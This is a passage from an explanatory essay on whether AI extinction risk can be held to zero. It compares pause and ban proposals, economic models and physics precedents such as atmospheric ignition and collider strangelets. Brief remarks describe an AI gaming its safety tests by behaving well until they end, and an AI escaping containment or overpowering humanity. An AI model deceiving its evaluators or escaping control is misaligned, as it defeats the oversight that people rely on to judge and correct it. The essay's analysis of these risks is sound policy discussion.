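Stop AI doesn't soften the rule of zero acceptable risk at all. It wants a permanent ban on AGI because no experiment can prove that AGI will be safe forever, so it can agree with critics who object that no developer could satisfy the rule.

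Demanding proof of permanent safety would rule out much besides AI. No experiment can prove that a biology laboratory will never release a virus that kills everyone, or that a vaccine will have no disastrous effect in 300 years. Stop AI doesn't propose to ban either, and it doesn't apply the demand to all AI. Its proposed cap on computing power would allow some specialised tools, and the group says the cap would keep a safe distance from general-purpose AI "at least for a little while", which is far from proof of permanent safety. A small network that helps biologists could also help somebody design a pathogen, and no experiment can prove that it never will. The group also wants governments to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, which would manage the danger through inspection rather than eliminate it.

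Stop AI could answer that general intelligence is different because it might want something. An intelligent machine might look for ways around its safety tests, such as behaving well until they are over. A vaccine can't do this, which is a serious reason to trust tests of such a machine less than tests of a vaccine. The group also points out that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.

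This answer changes the argument. Nothing has been proven safe forever, so the lack of such proof can't be the reason to ban one technology in particular. The reason has to be the evidence that this technology could be hostile and hard to stop. Stop AI's position then combines a rule against credible threats of ruin with a prediction that no developer will ever show that the threat is gone. The prediction may be right, but Stop AI has no experiment that proves it.

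Of the six replies, this one best fits the name "zero tolerance." Applied consistently, it would forbid everything that a literal limit of zero risk forbids, including walking to the shops. In practice, its supporters apply it only to AI, and they have to explain why.

### Which replies survive

The table applies each reply to the pedestrian and to three imaginary AI systems. The first system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, based on solid evidence, and does nothing to reduce other dangers. The second adds a 1% risk of extinction but lowers the risk from other causes by two percentage points. Nobody knows the risk from the third, but experts have a credible account of how it could kill everyone. For illustration, the table sets both the limit for "too small to matter" and the standard of proof at one in 100 million.

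| Reply | Crossing a street | AI with a one-in-a-billion risk | AI that adds 1% and removes 2% | AI with an unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (literal zero) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Too small to matter | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | No answer |
| Only global ruin | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Only risks imposed for gain | Forbidden | Forbidden if anyone profits | Forbidden if anyone profits | Forbidden if anyone profits |
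| Only increases in the total | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | No answer |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Allowed if only credible threats count | Allowed | Allowed only if "safe" refers to the total | Forbidden |
| Never build without permanent proof | Forbidden if applied consistently | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The appeal to gain and Stop AI's demand for permanent proof fail because neither, on its own, would permit a pedestrian to cross the street. The other four replies hold up, and they work better together than alone. The rule could apply only when there is a credible threat of global ruin. The developer would then have to show that the system does not raise humanity's total extinction risk by more than a negligible amount. Pedestrians and vaccine makers would not have to prove anything, but a company with a superintelligence of unknown risk would have to stop.

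Such a rule could keep superintelligence illegal for decades, or permanently if the evidence never became good enough. But it isn't zero tolerance, because it sets one threshold for how credible a threat must be and another for how small an increase in risk can be ignored.

Anyone who insists on zero extinction risk but accepts everyday risks, such as crossing the street, has to follow Taleb and colleagues and refuse to weigh anything against a credible threat of ruin. This rule works as long as only one of the options carries such a threat.

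## What if stopping AI carries a risk of extinction too?

A ban on superintelligence could also end in extinction. Governments might go to war over enforcing it, or an engineered plague might kill everyone before anyone had built an AI that could stop it. This objection is harder to answer than the one about crossing the street, because there are specific reasons to fear wars and plagues, and some people think AI would make them less likely. If they are right, building AI and banning it both carry a real chance of extinction. A limit of zero would then forbid both, as would Taleb and colleagues' rule.

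A government can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing lets the companies continue. It has to compare the chance of extinction from all causes if somebody builds superintelligence with the chance if nobody does. The no-increase claim depends on this comparison, which requires the kind of estimates that a zero limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The dangers that AI might reduce

Joseph Miller, the PauseAI campaigner who would accept a one-in-10,000 risk per model, relied partly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century. Ord gave AI one chance in ten, engineered pandemics one in 30, nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, and supervolcanoes one in 10,000. The risks other than AI total about 9%. More than half of that comes from two vague categories, "unforeseen" and "other" human-made dangers, and it is hard to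 say whether AI would reduce dangers that nobody has identified.

A critic in the same discussion thought Ord's figures were far too high, and put the chance that nuclear war causes extinction at about six in a trillion per year. Over a century, that is more than a million times lower than Ord's figure. The estimates differ partly because Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation that some people would survive, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

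Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take a position between the two. They think humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten that time by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred. AI could lengthen it again by designing vaccines or enforcing disarmament. But AI could also design pathogens, and they don't think anyone can say in advance which effect would be larger.

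### How a ban could go wrong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to start the debate about AI and extinction, now also worries about stopping AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some could be deadly, while others are only embarrassing, such as a pause that comes too early and makes people unwilling to try another.

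One danger is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly when a pause ends. Suppose a law stops companies from training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving. Once the law lapses, a company can use several years of accumulated progress at once, and the world faces a very powerful AI without having learned from the weaker ones that would have come before it. If the law lasts long enough, superintelligence might even run on a home computer, where nobody could police it. A ban could avoid this by also covering chips and research into algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but enforcing it would be much more intrusive.

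Enforcing a halt to AI development is itself dangerous. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat in secret, or accuse one another of cheating, and the dispute could turn into a war. An exemption for national security would move AI development into military laboratories. A worldwide inspection regime strong enough to prevent these problems might in time become a tyranny. Bostrom is more comfortable with smaller pauses, such as a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, or the United States and China both suspending large training runs while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

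Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these dangers, and most of them would lead to extinction only indirectly. A war over a treaty would cause extinction only if it left no survivors. The sudden jump would kill people only if the resulting AI were dangerous, and campaigners already say that AI is dangerous. The jump is a reason to design the pause carefully, but only a weak reason to build superintelligence now.

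### Two exceptions to drawing the line

*On extinction risk over time and AI* makes two exceptions, the first for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction. Such AI might, for example, produce a workable plan for switching to clean energy or find a way for the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals gradually. The author admits that this "might be a far cry" from cancelling out AI's own risk, but thinks it worth investigating.

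The second exception is for fates worse than extinction, such as a permanent Chinese dictatorship over the world. But beating China to superintelligence could also lead to such a fate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader feared that powerful people would align AI with themselves and hold everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines do everything better, though this would not deter a sadist. Anyone who relies on this exception therefore has to compare the chances of permanent tyranny with and without AI, just as the first exception requires comparing extinction risks.

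### Adding up the totals

Suppose that dangers other than AI have a 9% chance of causing extinction over the next century, spread evenly across the years. (This treats all of Ord's catastrophes as extinctions, which overstates the risk.) Suppose also that a ban or pause adds a 1% chance of extinction through war or disorder. Finally, suppose that superintelligence built today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that if it doesn't, it halves the danger from everything else.

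If nobody ever builds the AI, the total risk of extinction is about 10%. If a company builds it now, there is a 10% chance that AI causes extinction and, in the 90% of cases where humanity survives that, a 4.5% chance that something else does. The total is 10% + 0.9 × 4.5%, or about 14%. The table also includes a 20-year pause, with and without successful safety research.

| Choice | Risk from AI itself | Total chance of extinction over the century |
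|---|---|---|
| Never build | None | 10% |
| Build now | 10% | 14% |
| Pause for 20 years, research succeeds | 2% | 8% |
| Pause for 20 years, research achieves nothing | 10% | 16% |

A zero limit rules out every option in the table. A planner who wanted the lowest total risk of extinction would choose the pause if the research seemed likely enough to succeed, and a permanent ban otherwise. Building now would carry less total risk than a permanent ban only if AI's own risk were just under 6% or lower.

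The critic's low estimates of other dangers make AI much harder to justify. If nuclear war at the critic's rate were the only other danger, and the ban itself were harmless, even an AI that abolished nuclear war would need an extinction risk below about six in ten billion to be justified. That limit is far stricter than any Stuart Russell has proposed. The argument that superintelligence would protect against other disasters works only if those disasters are fairly likely.

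### What economists would accept

The economist Charles Jones also counts the benefits of AI for people who survive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Judging by what Americans pay for safety, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. The first year's risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises faster than their consumption, and the planner switches the AI off once that value reaches ten years' consumption.

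When that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones called this result "surprising" in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. It also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's expected loss is 12% and its gain is 10%, so the planner never switches the AI on.

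If risk aversion is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. The planner stops AI after four and a half years, by which time everyone is 57% richer and has faced a 4% risk of extinction.

Jones also considers a single gamble at launch, which *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* likens to Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter". With risk aversion of 2, the planner accepts at most a 4.9% chance of extinction to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. The benefit of longer lives isn't capped as the benefit of wealth is, because Jones measures longer lives in the same units as the lives that extinction would cut short.

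This model does support a limit of zero in one special case, where AI makes people richer without making them live longer. The acceptable risk then shrinks towards zero as the planner gives the distant future more weight. But if AI halves the death rate, that extra weight can push the limit above 90%. Jones also points out that the planner treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone as equally bad. Many people think the second is far worse and would want a stricter limit.

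Growiec and Prettner set a much stricter limit. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI has taken over all important decisions and the economy grows at 30%. In their main case, where risk aversion is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, an immediate one-off risk is acceptable only below 0.28%. The limit depends heavily on risk aversion, falling from 45% when risk aversion is 1 to about one in 87,000 when it is 2.

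The limits from their formula depend almost as much on another assumption, that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to stay alive. In the main case, this puts people so close to the ceiling on well-being that a year of life is worth more than 400 years' consumption to them, compared with six years' consumption in Jones's work. With Jones's value of life, the same formula would allow a risk of about 16%, so 0.28% is not a robust estimate of the risk a sensible society would take.

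They also consider a yearly extinction risk that rises with consumption, and conclude that the planner should never build such an AI. In this version, the risk keeps rising as long as the economy grows and the AI does nothing to reduce it, so extinction is eventually certain. When they instead let the yearly risk level off, the planner accepts a risk of up to about one in 11,000 per year. The conclusion that the planner should never build the AI therefore depends on assuming that the risk grows without limit and that nobody acts to reduce it.

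### The deaths that a delay would cost

Bostrom's main argument for building superintelligence is that it might cure disease and ageing, which cause most of the world's roughly 170,000 deaths each day. Because these people will die anyway without a cure, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

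In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at launch, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

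Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and remarks that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Ageing would kill everyone alive today, but humanity would survive through their children and grandchildren. A campaigner who opposes any chance of human extinction can therefore accept Bostrom's point about ageing and still object to launching the AI. His argument works only for someone who thinks extinction is bad solely because of the people it kills.

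Developers could also delay the launch instead of launching at once or never. In a second model, safety research gradually reduces the risk, and Bostrom recommends waiting as long as the research saves more expected years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the formula gives a wait of about 19 months, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4%.

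The model exaggerates the harm of waiting because it assumes that everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. With the real death rate, the wait in the example doubles to just over three years and the risk at launch falls to about 1%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity instead. In one case, the risk from AI again starts at 10% and halves every year, and success would end all the other dangers. If those dangers amount to 9% a century, waiting about six years gives the lowest total chance of extinction. If the only other danger is nuclear war at the critic's rate, the best wait is about 33 years. Waiting is less attractive when safety research is slow. If research removed only 2% of the remaining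 risk each year, the planner would launch at a risk of about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is better to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers can study the real system. He says none of this is a policy recommendation.

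Olle Häggström, who has learned a great deal from Bostrom, called the position abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and says nothing about consent, which Häggström thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people want this bargain, and thinks most would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. No survey has settled that, but the surgery comparison assumes a patient who agrees to the operation.

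In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Another critic pointed out that the simplest model would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the comparison to surgery in that case.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out what follows from caring only about people who already exist. Bostrom doesn't claim this is the correct view, but thinks it may be one part of it. In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. One reader replied that favouring the living is very different from not caring whether humanity ends. Others asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance of longer lives through ordinary medicine. Bostrom agreed that progress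 there would justify a longer wait. According to the paper, a delay of 50 years could make sense if effective treatments for ageing were on the way.

### How supporters of a pause answer

Supporters of a pause can reply that the other extinction risks are too small to justify hurrying. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* expects many disasters that could disrupt civilisation, perhaps for millennia, but hardly any that would kill everyone. The commenter thinks the nearest candidate, a form of biotechnology, is at least several decades away without AI. Even its arrival wouldn't mean immediate doom, just as large nuclear arsenals have existed for decades without a nuclear war. This argument is persuasive for literal extinction but less so for catastrophes in general, which also matter a great deal and which AI might help prevent.

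A pause also keeps the choice open. A government that waits ten years can still build superintelligence afterward, but it can't go back if it builds it and loses control. Humanity as a whole keeps that choice, although, as Bostrom points out, the people who die in those ten years lose it. He also doubts that the choice would stay open, because each new group of officials could intend to launch and still put it off.

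Their third answer is that researchers can use the time to make AI safer. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still fall. In the table of totals, a pause in which nobody learned anything had the worst result. The commenter who wants a pause of several decades therefore supports it only if researchers work hard on alignment throughout. Some safety researchers would start the pause only when tests show that a model is becoming dangerous, so that they could study more capable systems and spend less time waiting without any benefit.

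Stop AI and the sponsors of the American bill can use only the first of these answers, because a permanent ban gives up the option to build superintelligence and so leaves safety research without a use. They have to argue that humanity will be safer without superintelligence in every future century, including those when other technologies have become much more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetically enhanced geniuses have worked out how to do it safely.

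## What limits have been proposed for experiments that might destroy the world?

Physicists have had to decide at least twice what chance of destroying the world was acceptable. Before the first atomic test in 1945, one senior scientist reportedly set the limit at three in a million. When a new particle collider caused alarm in 1999, its defenders accepted bounds as high as one in 10,000, and a critic later asked for less than one in a quadrillion per year. None of them proposed a limit of zero, although in both cases some physicists thought the disaster was physically impossible.

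### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If a bomb started this reaction, and the energy heated the neighbouring air enough to continue it, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, consulted Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

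A fire of this kind spreads only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air gives off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the gains with the losses in a classified report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, in which the nuclei react about as often as their size allows. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter.

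Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the public a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe, 1946). He wrote that the air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even in a star, one of the most likely reactions takes millions of years to use up its fuel, which is at least 10<sup>14</sup> times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, but a small pocket of hot air or water cools almost at once. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins".

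Konopinski and his colleagues were less emphatic. They allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and concluded that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but called for further research into such risks. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, as the Manhattan Project had gone ahead with its test.

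The comparison is a little unfair to Los Alamos, because the three physicists wrote their report in 1946, the year after the test. Earlier calculations had convinced Bethe that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and he said that on the day he worried only that it might not go off. But Häggström is right that the experimental evidence was missing. Physicists at Oak Ridge only measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei in the early 1950s, without knowing why their superiors wanted the figures. They found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

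### Compton's three in a million

The only known limit from the Manhattan Project comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as telling her it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

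Taken literally, Compton's remark about the Nazis means accepting no risk, but the limit he reportedly used was well above zero. Stuart Russell similarly speaks of absolute certainty, then asks for a risk of no more than one in 100 million per year.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. AI Impacts suggests accepting this risk may have been reasonable given what Compton thought was at stake. That argument is stronger for 1942 than for July 1945, when Germany had already surrendered.

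Probably no one ever calculated such a risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the report by Konopinski and his colleagues contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. But Compton lived for three years after the interview and apparently never corrected it. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and regarded a risk of that size as roughly the most he could accept.

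Bethe tried for decades to discredit the three-in-a-million figure, but his explanation for it kept changing. In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In a 1991 interview, reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said instead that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still frightened. In 2000 he told Kent through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". On any of these accounts, the figure shows at most how much danger Compton would have accepted, not how dangerous the test was.

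### The strangelet scare at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that such a machine could make particles called strangelets. He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but this did little to reduce alarm in the press. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger.

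Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, pick up electrons until its charge was negative again, and then attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how such a strangelet might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they surround any nucleus.

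The Brookhaven committee (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) published its assessment as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, and very small lumps of it, called strangelets, to last long enough to do harm and have a negative charge. The collider would also have to be able to make them. The committee thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. Making one would be like "producing an ice cube in a furnace". A deliberately generous calculation for one small negative strangelet put the chance of producing it at about 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup> over the collider's lifetime.

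Because nobody fully understands strange matter, physicists also looked for places where similar collisions occur naturally. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years, causing some 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei without destroying it. This argument has a gap, because a strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving at enormous speed and would probably break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost still from the start.

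Dar and colleagues, of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, closed the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would drift into the gas clouds from which stars form, and later destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers observe only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this, Dar and colleagues put the risk of running RHIC for ten years below two in 100 million. The committee's bounds, based on the Moon's survival, ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

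Both groups made their results sound more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound allows a yearly risk of two in a billion, which over 500 million years adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of its paper, the committee said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, it removed the phrase and said that it would not try to decide what an acceptable limit was. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had already authorised the experiments, partly because of the first version.

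CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions at about 30 times the energy, in an experiment called ALICE. The supernova argument left a safety margin 53,000 times smaller for ALICE, which works out to an upper bound of roughly one in 10,000 per year. Dar and colleagues advised looking for better arguments in that case.

### Kent's arithmetic

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bound of two in 100 million by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argues that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's assessment, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the two numbers was "absurd". His reaction is intuitive, since two in 100 million is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a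 shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about, but a shark attack kills one person, whereas the bound is on the risk of killing everyone.

The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the risk were higher than the bound, astronomers would probably have noticed something, such as a missing Moon or too many supernovae. The true risk could be anywhere below the bound, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He recommends asking whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound. If they would not, the bound alone is not enough reassurance, and the case for safety has to rest on theory as well. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, lists ways the astronomical evidence could fail, but none of them affects the theoretical arguments.

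He gets his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste. These required operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million per year. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people, so the rule tolerates about five millionths of a death per year. Spreading the same expected loss over an accident that kills six billion gives

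(10<sup>−6</sup> × 5) / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> per year,

or one in a quadrillion. Kent wants the risk to be much lower even than that, because people are usually more averse to one huge loss than to many small ones. He then adds future generations. Ten billion people living for 100 years each, over the billion years the Earth has left, make 10<sup>17</sup> lives, which tightens the limit to 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

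Even 10<sup>−15</sup> is ten million times stricter than the looser end of Russell's range, and that figure depends on treating the waste rule as a limit on total deaths. The rule applied to the people most exposed to a site. Someone could equally read it as a promise that no individual will face more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk. A collider could then run at that level of risk however many people it endangered. Kent also leaves out the experiment's benefits, and he admits that this criticism is partly fair. An unforeseen discovery might save many lives, and the chance of such a discovery could easily be greater than 10<sup>−15</sup>.

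Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at between one in a billion and one in 100 million per year. Russell also appeals to asteroids and arrives at about the same limit. Kent does not see why one danger should excuse another that people can easily avoid. He says an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

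| Source | Figure | What it was | Expected deaths at that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, once | Highest acceptable risk | 7,000 |
| Brookhaven committee, first version | About 1 in 10,000 over ten years | Bound it called comfortable | 600,000 |
| Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million over ten years | Bound they called safe | 120 |
| Asteroid test | About 1 in a billion per year | Proposed limit | 6 per year |
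| Kent, present lives only | 10<sup>−15</sup> per year | Proposed limit | 0.000006 per year |
| Kent, with future lives | 10<sup>−22</sup> per year | Proposed limit | 0.00001 per year |

Kent doesn't ask for zero risk, but he wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and wants experts with no stake in the project to help check whether it meets them. Planners of missions to Mars have tried something like this, with a limit of one in a million for the samples they bring back. Some people say that limits as strict as Kent's would stop all progress, and he says he would reconsider if somebody showed that they did. He thinks physicists could have tightened the Brookhaven bounds a great deal with more theory and some cautious trial runs.

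### When the calculation may be wrong

A limit of one in a quadrillion raises a problem that Kent's arithmetic doesn't solve, because no chain of reasoning is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

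Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

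One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, despite having good reason to be careful. The supernova argument takes around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it fails somewhere.

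RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety assessment that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets regularly collapsed, every physicist would live on one that had not. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then considered CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if CERN's argument was flawed would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a probability that low, and wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

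This part of their case is weaker because the result depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows. A flaw in the supernova argument would not be evidence of danger, since strangelets would still have to be stable, negatively charged and able to form in intense heat. If the chance of disaster under those conditions is one in a billion, rather than one in a thousand, then possible mistakes add almost nothing to the report's figure.

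A safety case is also stronger when it rests on several independent arguments. CERN's case that black holes posed no danger had three layers. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they lost their charge as well, the dangerous kinds would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the layers were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion. The layers share some physics, so the true chance is higher.

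Ord and colleagues accept that their paper may be mistaken, but a reader who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

### Is there a law of physics that makes AI safe?

In these disputes, a physicist could call a risk zero only by showing that a law of nature forbids the disaster. Bethe called a fire in the atmosphere "impossible" on these grounds, because the loss of energy through X-rays would prevent it. A record of harmless collisions, however long, can only show that the risk is below some number greater than zero.

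If a sound argument implies that ignition is impossible, the first half of the formula is zero, but the second half remains. Bethe wrote in 1946 that some scientists might see "a remote chance" of a mistake in theoretical physics, though he thought nuclear war was an immeasurably greater danger. Los Alamos did make a serious mistake eight years later. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A 50-megaton Soviet bomb has since been detonated and did not ignite the atmosphere, which together with the Oak Ridge measurements leaves very little doubt about ignition.

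AI has no such law, and AI Impacts notes that theories of intelligence lack the firm foundations of nuclear physics. The closest argument to Bethe's is that a model is too weak to do great harm whatever its goals, just as a bomb is too cool to ignite nitrogen. METR relied mainly on this argument when it rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low. But nobody can calculate how capable an AI would have to be to overpower humanity, whereas physicists could calculate the temperature at which the air would ignite.

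There is no natural record of superintelligences appearing many times without causing harm, as there is for particle collisions on the Moon. The good record of earlier AI models doesn't make up for this, because newer models are more capable. At Brookhaven, by contrast, theory suggested that strangelets were even less likely at the new energies than in older machines that had already run safely.

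A closer precedent may be the genetic engineering of the 1970s, when biologists worried that combining DNA from different organisms would create deadly germs. They had no theory good enough to settle the question. The biochemist Paul Berg recalled that his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". In 1974, scientists observed the committee's requested moratorium on some experiments, although they had no estimate of the risk. A conference the following year let most of the work resume under strict rules, without proof that the risk was zero, and forbade the most dangerous kinds. Regulators relaxed many of the rules as evidence of safety built up. However, the biologists could learn from small, contained experiments, which will be harder with an AI system clever enough to escape.

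The possibility of error matters much more for claims that AI is safe than for warnings that it is dangerous. Adding a one-in-100,000 chance of an overlooked disaster to an estimate of 10% raises it only to 10.001%, but it would make a one-in-a-billion estimate 10,000 times higher. Developers who tried to meet PauseAI's demand for "provably safe AI" would face this problem even with a computer-checked proof. The computer could rule out mathematical errors, but not a wrong assumption about how the AI or the world works, like the missing lithium reaction. If an AI with a flawed proof had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a year, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in ten million to stay within Russell's looser limit. Ord and colleagues considered even a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw a generous assumption for the collider's safety argument.

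## How close to zero must the risk be when samples are brought back from Mars?

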